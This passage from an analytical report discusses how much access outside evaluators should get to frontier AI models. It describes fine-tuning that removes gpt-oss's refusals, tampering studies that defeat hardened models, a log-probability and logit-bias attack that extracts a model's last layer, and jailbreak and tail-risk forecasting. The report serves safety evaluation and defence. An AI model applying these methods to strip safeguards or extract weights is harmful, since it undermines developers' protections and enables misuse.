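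The broadest proposal, access parity, would give outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The EU's code of practice already expects in-house evaluators to have the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Parity would extend that access to outside evaluators without requiring regulators to predict which methods will matter next year.

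However, parity would give a company that never examines activations a reason not to start, because until it did, it would owe outsiders no access to them. The minimum standard is needed partly for this reason. Equal tools are also of limited use without enough time. Parity would have given Apollo the steering methods that Anthropic's own staff used on Opus 4.6, but Apollo declined to assess that model partly because the further experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop.

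## The case that evaluators should have the access an attacker would have

Another proposal compares outside evaluators' access with that of people who might misuse the model, whereas access parity compares it with that of the company's own staff. Whoever arranges the test identifies those people and what they could do to the model, then gives the evaluator at least the same means. That may not require much access if people can reach the model only through a chat window, but it requires a great deal once anyone can download the weights.

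OpenAI takes this position on models with public weights. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company says that testing should ideally reflect the ways other people can modify the model after release, including by fine-tuning. Other developers had estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can change.

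### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What they can do | What a faithful test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product user | Write prompts, retry, split a task into harmless-looking parts | The product with safeguards on, and a helpful-only version |
| Fine-tuning customer | Also train the model on their own examples, subject to the provider's checks | The same service with the same checks |
| Insider or thief with the weights | Train or alter the model in any way, with no filters or monitoring | White-box or de facto white-box access, plus suitable data and computing power |
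| Anyone, once the weights are public | The same, with no time limit, and share the altered model | The same, plus an allowance for methods that don't exist yet |

The biology test Gryphon Free Response, on which gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, can serve as an example for all four. Suppose OpenAI had first offered gpt-oss as a closed product.

A product user would run into the refusals, and some users would get past them. The evaluator then has two things to measure: how hard the refusals are to get past, which requires the real product, and what users obtain once they succeed, which a helpful-only version can show. Wallace and colleagues measured the second for o3, a closed model. They took the scores of its helpful-only version as an upper estimate of what users could get through jailbreaks or by splitting up their questions.

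A fine-tuning customer could train on examples as well, but the provider can inspect those examples and reject some. An evaluator who skips the inspection learns what the model can do, but not whether a customer could make it do the same. The inspection is imperfect, though. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which researchers got harmful training past such checks, and others in which harmless training data weakened a model's refusals by accident. A customer might therefore unlock some of the biology answers without meaning to.

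A thief who stole the model's weights would face no checks. They could train away the refusals and then train the model in biology, as OpenAI did when it raised gpt-oss above the expert score. Running the stolen copy would take little equipment, since the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. An insider might be unable to copy the weights but could have things a thief lacks, such as the developer's training settings or a ready-made helpful-only version.

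Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same technical access as someone who stole them. The average attacker's skill also matters much less, because one capable group can remove the model's refusals and post the result for others to download. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already online. OpenAI can't revoke access to gpt-oss or add new safeguards to copies that people already have.

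For the last two kinds of attacker, refusals provide almost no protection. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including five that researchers had hardened against attack, scored above 0.74 under at least one method that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The models were small, with up to eight billion weights, but the finding gives little reason to count a refusal as a missing capability when the attacker has the weights.

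The four kinds describe attackers' access, but attackers also differ in money, skill and patience. Having more of these doesn't always mean having more access, since an intelligence service can buy a chat subscription and an amateur can download gpt-oss. An evaluator has to settle what access the attacker has, and how much money, skill and patience, before deciding what to try.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

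The skilled attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss can collect specialised data, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. However, the attacker may be able to afford the computing power. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is within the attacker's seven-figure budget, though it leaves out any experiments leading up to the training run.

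The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting the model's performance on general science questions. For biology, they added training on specialist questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and web searching.

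The resulting model did very well on written questions but worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it on that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

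For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. This made little difference, partly because the model's failures were mostly general ones, such as giving up too soon or mismanaging slow commands. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Even among attackers with identical access to the model, what that result means can depend on the target. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

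The biology result is weaker evidence for giving evaluators the access a thief would have than the jump from 0.0 suggests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the browsing tool. An evaluator with a helpful-only version and a good search tool might have found much of that improvement without access to the weights. But OpenAI had to do the remaining training to find out how much it would add.

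The comparison with o3 also mixes two kinds of attacker. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the access of someone who has the weights, and o3 with the access of a product user. This comparison is reasonable as long as nobody steals o3. To estimate what a thief could get from o3, OpenAI would have had to give it the same biology training. OpenAI had already tried an early version of the method on o4-mini, another closed model.

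### METR's review

METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not test the model. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini. It considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, and reported more clearly which failures were refusals. It also reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the earlier version had overestimated performance.

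METR counted five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. METR cared about this because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model that also passed ProtocolQA might have qualified as High, but outsiders couldn't tell. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them. Outside readers can therefore see how hard OpenAI tried to elicit gpt-oss's capabilities, but not how close the model came to the High threshold.

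The thresholds are part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one at OpenAI's request. It says the approval process didn't change its conclusions.

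### Stolen weights

For a closed model, the attacker principle justifies giving evaluators much more than query access mainly if someone might steal the weights or an insider might misuse them. Developers already plan for both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases the attackers it plans for on what the model can do. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and small teams, who might misuse the product or steal the weights if an opportunity arises. If it could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, the attackers include well-resourced groups working with stolen or modified weights. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic adds leading states and malicious insiders, including its own chief executive.

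For the two more dangerous levels, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to following it unilaterally. It uses the threat of theft to decide how well developers should guard the weights, not how hard evaluators should test the model. Its rules for external review give reviewers a lightly redacted copy of its risk report but don't guarantee them access to the model.

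Even a developer with good security has reason to test a model with the access a thief would have, because the right amount of security depends on what a thief would gain. If the developer tests only the product, which refuses harmful requests, a low score may lead it to conclude that the model is harmless and guard the weights too lightly. That score would stop being relevant once the weights were stolen.

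Deeper testing doesn't always change the decision about how to protect a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore knows that the weights need strong protection, whether or not further training would make the model more dangerous. Testing with the access that someone who stole the weights would have is more informative when a model seems safely below a threshold to evaluators who can only query it.

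Such testing may also need to happen well before launch, because insiders and thieves can reach a model before its release. METR argued more broadly in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Evaluators can be targets too. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. But evaluators need only to be able to use a thief's methods, and de facto white-box access can allow that without giving them a copy of the weights.

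### Attackers who come later

A test that matches today's attacker may not match a later one. The developer can always test again, and if the model is closed it can also strengthen the safeguards, but it can't withdraw copies of weights it has made public. METR pointed out that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker in the gpt-oss study left out a related case. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

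Later attackers may also have better options than an old model. Partly for this reason, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and OpenAI probably underestimated the other models because it hadn't given them the same extra training. These results make the added danger from gpt-oss look small, but the argument is less reassuring when developers use it repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

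Attackers may have months to work on a model that evaluators have only days to test. Evaluators can partly compensate with advantages that attackers lack, such as a model that doesn't refuse, the developer's own training methods and many experiments running at once. OpenAI used its best internal training techniques on gpt-oss to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do. On this reasoning, an evaluator with little time should get more access than the expected attacker. More access doesn't fully make up for less time, because thousands of users trying things for a year may find a method that a small team with excellent tools never thinks of.

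Zora Che and colleagues, who test open-weight models by tampering with them, borrow a rule from engineering to justify going further than the expected attacker. Engineers test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. The equivalent for a capability test is to add a safety margin. Let $S$ be the evaluator's score, $T$ the score at which the capability becomes dangerous, and $m$ an allowance for what attackers might add. The developer applies the stronger protections if

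$$S + m \ge T.$$

Suppose $T$ is 60 and an evaluator who can only query the model measures a score of 30 (the numbers are invented). Adding a margin of 20 gives 50, which is below $T$, so the model passes. If an attacker could add 35 points by fine-tuning, the margin was too small. An evaluator who had done the same fine-tuning would have measured 65 and seen that the model exceeds $T$.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it treats a one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. It adds safety margins, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The hard part is choosing the margin, $m$. In the gpt-oss study, training greatly raised one biology score but barely changed the score on professional hacking challenges, so a margin large enough for the first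 would be needlessly strict for the second. Setting a sensible margin requires someone to have done the deeper test on similar models, so margins can reduce the need for attacker-level access but can't remove it.

### Does this overstate the risk?

The comparison with engineering is weak because training can give a model new skills, whereas a heavier load doesn't make a bridge a different bridge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Their final scores therefore don't measure what a novice could achieve alone, and a regulator who read them that way might restrict a product that is safe in its users' hands.

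Tampering can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the evaluator measures only whether it complies with harmful requests. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much general ability a model could lose, some of the altered models complied but may no longer have been capable enough to provide practical help.

These errors matter less when the result is low. If researchers push a model harder than any likely attacker could and it still stays below the threshold, the result is more reassuring because the test was exaggerated. OpenAI reached this kind of conclusion about gpt-oss, although outsiders have to take the threshold on trust. When the result is high, evaluators need to check whether the attackers in question have the data, skill and money to reproduce it.

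Evaluators can publish a separate score for each kind of attacker, as Wallace and colleagues partly did when they reported results for gpt-oss as released, with its refusals removed, and after the full training. The first two scores are most relevant to whether to offer a model as a closed product, and the third to whether to publish its weights. If only the third is high, the developer might still sell access to the model but would have good reason to keep the weights private and guard them well.

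## Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving an evaluator the same access as someone who had stolen the model. The evaluator could misuse that access, or a thief could steal it from them. Developers have to weigh these risks against what a deeper test might reveal.

### What a developer could lose

Training a leading model takes years of research and a lot of computing, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result almost for free. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, describes this case and others.

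Each additional evaluator gives attackers another target. If each of ten evaluators independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year (an invented figure), the developer would face almost a 10% chance of at least one. Some evaluators are small non-profits, which can't defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large company can.

A rival who learned how a company trains its models could build a similar one without stealing any weights. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over information about the data centres where the company trains AI. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review models for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

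Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by sending automated queries to OpenAI's models on a large scale. An evaluator who receives the raw chain of thought, or the probability of every token, has better material for distillation than a customer who sees only the answers.

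Helpful-only models bring a more immediate danger, because a dishonest evaluator, or someone using an evaluator's stolen password, could ask one for help with a cyberattack. The evaluator's records are also sensitive, since attackers could use a list of prompts that defeated the safeguards.

Giving access to even a trustworthy evaluator takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, supervise the work and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people who know how to do this securely, that those people may be busy, and that a long evaluation could interfere with a release date.

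### How token probabilities revealed a model's last layer

Small features of an interface can also leak secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of several OpenAI models using two settings available to any customer. One returned log-probabilities, and the other, logit bias, let the customer add a number to a token's score to make the model more or less likely to choose it.

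In its last step, a language model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g(p)$, into a raw score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a matrix of weights, $W$:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, and $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is usually a few thousand. The matrix therefore has low rank, so the 100,000 scores can vary in only $h$ independent ways.

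If $h$ were 2, the lists of scores from two unrelated prompts would normally be enough to produce the list for any third prompt as a weighted sum. With a real model, a researcher collects lists from random prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the hidden dimension, $h$. The same calculation recovers $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

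OpenAI showed customers the log-probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but customers could push other tokens into the top five by adding a large logit bias. Carlini and colleagues did this for one small group of tokens after another, corrected for the added bias, and so recovered the scores for every token.

Finding the hidden dimension cost about $1 for a small model called ada, where it was 1,024, and $2 for babbage, where it was 2,048. Extracting their last layers cost $4 and $12, respectively. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the dimension cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the GPT-3.5 dimensions were correct but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not extract those models' last layers, which they estimated would have cost about ten times as much as finding the dimensions.

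A model's width is a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret. But the last layer is only a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method for extracting it to other layers, and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer alone. Their result is stronger evidence that interfaces can leak trade secrets than that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to steal a whole model.

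OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, including offering log-probabilities and logit bias only in separate queries. An attacker could still recover the scores using logit bias alone, but this would be slower and about ten times as expensive. An evaluator who needs only log-probabilities could do without logit bias.

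### What customers can see in late 2026

Public interfaces have since become much more restrictive. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic documented as of November 2026. The OpenAI entries come from the guide *Using GPT-6*, the reference page *Create chat completion* and the model page *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Anthropic entries come from the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The release notes list only changes, so a feature they don't mention may still exist. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how randomly the model chooses each token. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's answer, which the model must continue.

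| Feature | OpenAI, GPT-6 models | Anthropic, recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Not on GPT-6 Astra; on some smaller models with reasoning turned off | Not mentioned |
| Sampling settings | Not on GPT-6 Astra; on some smaller models with reasoning turned off | Can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Logit bias | Documented, from −100 to 100, but support for settings varies by model | Not mentioned |
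| Prefill | No setting documented | Can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Reasoning | A generated summary | Hidden by default on Claude Haiku 5.5; a summary on request |
| Fine-tuning | Not on GPT-6 Astra; existing customers can train some older models until 6 January 2027 | Not mentioned |

Google also offered logit bias, including on its PaLM 2 model, before it changed its interface in response to Carlini and colleagues.

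Only some of the withdrawals of access since 2023 have been explained as security measures. In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting called "echo", which had let them see the probability of each token in their own prompt. Carlini and colleagues describe both this restriction and the changes that followed their own attack as defences.

The later changes are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra would not support log-probabilities or custom sampling settings, but gave no reason. For earlier models, an error message quoted in the customer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* states only that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic dropped sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, and presented the errors on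 Haiku 5.5 as something for programmers to know when upgrading. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, so developers may partly want to hinder rivals, but some of these changes could equally be ordinary engineering decisions.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Customers quoted the notice, which gives a January deadline, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The loss to evaluators may be small, because the service had not kept up with newer models. One customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it covered only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

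At the start of 2024, an ordinary customer could get log-probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning for at least some OpenAI models. Charnock and colleagues put all three in the second of their Access Levels. An evaluator who wants them for GPT-6 Astra now needs a special arrangement with OpenAI, so the developer's willingness to make exceptions matters more than it used to.

### Which kinds of access carry which risks

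The RUSI study offers a way to decide which exceptions are dangerous. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. They then rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. The table gives their ratings for five of these kinds of access, with a dash where they gave none.

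| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | medium | low | – | high | medium | low |
| Reading internals | high | medium | – | medium | medium | high |
| Changing internals | medium | – | high | high | high | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | medium | high |
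| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | medium | low | high |

They also rated the risks from stolen passwords and from accounts that stay open too long. Almost every kind of access carries these risks, so a developer has to deal with them even if evaluators can only send queries.

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation data as among the least dangerous. The first row of their table groups ordinary answers with log-probabilities and the raw chain of thought, so by their ratings an evaluator could have all three without moving into a more dangerous category. But the row is too broad to show how much risk log-probabilities or the chain of thought adds.

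The rows for internals are so broad that they exaggerate some risks. "Reading internals" covers both looking at activations and reading the weights, but its high rating for theft is mostly based on the risk that someone copies the weights. An evaluator with de facto white-box access can study activations without being able to copy the weights. "Changing internals" covers everything from using a fine-tuning service to rewriting the model's safety controls. Tampering is so serious because it can affect everyone who uses the model afterwards, but customers never use the altered version if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer then deletes.

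The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. None of the incidents they describe involves an evaluator leaking a closed model. This is mildly reassuring, but companies disclose few incidents, and they have given few evaluators deep access, so there has been little opportunity for such a leak.

### What changes with a vetted evaluator

Several of the developers' worries apply to every customer. Anyone with an account can look for ways around the safeguards or collect answers for distillation, and before the interfaces changed, anyone could have extracted a model's last layer. Refusing an evaluator ordinary queries would do little to reduce these risks while thousands of other customers can send the same queries. A developer also knows much more about an evaluator than about most customers, and can log the evaluator's sessions, screen its staff and forbid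 them to store outputs for training.

The extraction study shows how such an arrangement can work. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission in advance and checked their results. The researchers deleted the data from the attack and withheld the numbers OpenAI considered sensitive, including the width of GPT-3.5. Through the study, OpenAI learned of a weakness that others could have exploited.

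Helpful-only models are different because customers can't normally get them. A contract strongly discourages an evaluator from misusing one, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the evaluator's password. The threat is realistic, since METR's key for public models was stolen. However, developers already accept a similar risk for commercial reasons. OpenAI gives approved security professionals specially trained models for tasks such as testing whether a software flaw can be exploited, and Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has verified. A company that can vet customers for these models can probably vet a handful of evaluators for a helpful-only model and give them passwords that expire when the work ends.

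Contracts are much weaker protection for anything an evaluator can copy or remember. Meta had approved the researchers who received LLaMA, but the weights still became public. A company working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused it, but the incident shows that a contract doesn't prevent carelessness. Developers therefore have a strong case against handing over the weights or a full account of their training methods. They have a weaker case against letting an evaluator use log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, provided those machines can prevent the weights from being copied elsewhere.

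Vetting doesn't solve the problem of staff time, and at first it makes it worse, because background checks and secure systems take work to set up. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that developers and evaluators don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch, and a single staff member to coordinate each one. The work also depends on what the evaluator asks for. Turning on log-probabilities for one account should take much less work than building a secure way to run experiments on activations. A shortage of staff is therefore a better reason to delay access to activations than to refuse log-probabilities.

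## How many samples a query-only test needs

When a developer withholds log-probabilities and fine-tuning, an evaluator can still ask the model the same question many times and count the successes. Because the model picks its tokens at random, it may fail a task on the first try and solve it on the fiftieth. More attempts let the evaluator catch rarer successes, but they become expensive when each one takes an AI agent hours of work.

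### Rare successes

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.001, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success. An evaluator who sees only failures might report that the model can't do the task. Raising the chance of seeing a success to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. A user who tries 1,000 times after release has a 63% chance of succeeding.

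The same formula shows what a run of failures rules out. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 failures leave room for a success rate of up to 3%, and 3,000 failures for one of up to 0.1%. No number of failures brings the bound to zero.

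Measuring a rare success rate $p$ takes many more attempts than detecting a single success. When $p$ is 0.001, an evaluator needs about 100,000 attempts to get the standard error down to a tenth of $p$. An evaluator who stops at the first success and reports one success in $n$ attempts saves effort but will, on average, overestimate this $p$ almost sevenfold. UK AISI has released a safer way to save attempts, a tool called optstop that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

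### From one task to a whole benchmark

For a set of tasks, researchers often report pass@k, the average probability that a model solves a task at least once in $k$ attempts. The simplest estimate, which puts the observed success rate into the formula above, is too low on average. For example, if a task has $p = 0.5$ and the model makes two attempts, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The estimate is 0 after no successes, 0.75 after one and 1 after two, so its expected value is 0.625.

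The standard estimator avoids this bias. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts succeeded,

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$ made, that contain only failures. Any $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction equals that on average. In the example, the estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average to the correct 0.75 when weighted by their probabilities. The estimator works only when $k$ is no larger than $n$, since 1,000 attempts can't be chosen from 100.

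Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of tasks solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The improvement often roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining failures by the same factor. This was puzzling because on any single task the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

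Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest tasks. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks whose $p$ is well above $1/k$, and probably not those whose $p$ is well below it. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/k$. If tasks are spread evenly between $p=0$ and $p=1$, the calculation is simple:

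$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. A single task with $p = 0.5$ has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. The unsolved share falls more slowly when more of the tasks are very hard. If the share of tasks with success rates below $x$ is proportional to $x^{0.3}$, a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share.

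Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why one version of Llama 3 was an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak it, its resistance fell faster than any power law. They got past its refusals on every prompt within their budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average decline. The difficulty for an evaluator is that most of the later gains come from tasks the model hasn't solved yet, which the evaluator knows least about.

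### Forecasting from a small sample

There are several methods for predicting pass@k when $k$ is much larger than the number of attempts an evaluator can run. A common one plots the results for small $k$ on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) criticizes this method partly because the points all come from the same attempts and so aren't independent, and partly because the power law it assumes may not appear until $k$ is large.

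They instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that best fit the observed counts, and give extra attempts to the hardest tasks. The forecast then follows from a product given in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026):

$$1-\text{pass@}k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

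Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the evenly spread case, and the product reduces to $1/(k+1)$. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

However, the beta distribution is an assumption, and a small sample can't confirm it. Suppose an evaluator tries each task once and half succeed. Every task might have $p = 0.5$, or the model might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. With two attempts per task, the model would solve 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. Adding more tasks wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but trying each task a second time would.

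Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that the problem persists at any fixed number of attempts per task. They then measured it on public data from older models. With only 16 attempts per task to go on, a Llama 3 model's failure rate on a mathematics benchmark after 1,000 attempts could have been between 0.09% and 17%, even with unlimited similar tasks. The full data, with 10,000 attempts per task, gave a rate of 6.7%. A modest increase in attempts per task can help a great deal, since 64 attempts narrowed the range to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

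A beta forecast gives a single number within that uncertainty, and it can be badly wrong. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model had a success rate of 0.13% on one problem and above 20% on all the others. The beta curve didn't capture the outlier, and it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, when the real figure was probably about 0.2%. On the other three sets of results that Singh and Singh examined, the forecast failure rates were too high. That error is more worrying in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is. One of these three sets covered 140 programming problems, 87 of which the model never solved in 10,000 attempts. Nobody can tell from those results whether the 87 are impossible for the model or just extremely hard.

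### Forecasting the worst prompt

The forecasts above concern repeated attempts at the same tasks. Once a model is released, its users also write prompts that no evaluator has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how likely each prompt is to produce a given behavior, such as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases. If one in every $n$ prompts has a probability above $Q(n)$, then each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by roughly the same factor.

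For example, suppose the figure is $10^{-3}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-2}$ for one in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps shrinking by a third at each step, it will be 4/3 for one prompt in 10,000 (a probability of about 5%) and 8/9 for one in 100,000 (about 13%). Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation and extend it.

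In their main test, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But they mostly calculated the probabilities from log-probabilities instead of sampling. When they relied on sampling alone, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or more than a million answers in total. An evaluator could use fewer prompts, but 100 answers per prompt would still usually miss any behavior with a probability far below 1%.

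These forecasts also depend on the evaluation prompts resembling the ones users will write. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. If the model reacts quite differently to those prompts, its reactions to ordinary ones won't reveal this. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, who are likely to find the dangerous prompts much sooner than they would by chance.

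An evaluator can also search for the rare behavior in stages instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with random prompts, keeps those that come closest to producing the behavior, and generates variations on them. If the best tenth advance at each of four stages, the final group represents about one prompt in 10,000 from the original distribution. The method requires only query access, and in some cases as few as 200 queries, but it needs a score that shows how close each prompt came. Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive answers, for which such scores are easy to define. A hacking challenge that reports only success or failure doesn't provide one. The resulting probability also applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, which in this study was artificial.

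Deeper access can make sampling much more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 attempts just for a 95% chance of seeing one case. The method steers the activations of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. Someone limited to queries can't use it because it requires access to the activations.

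### Longer attempts and more tokens

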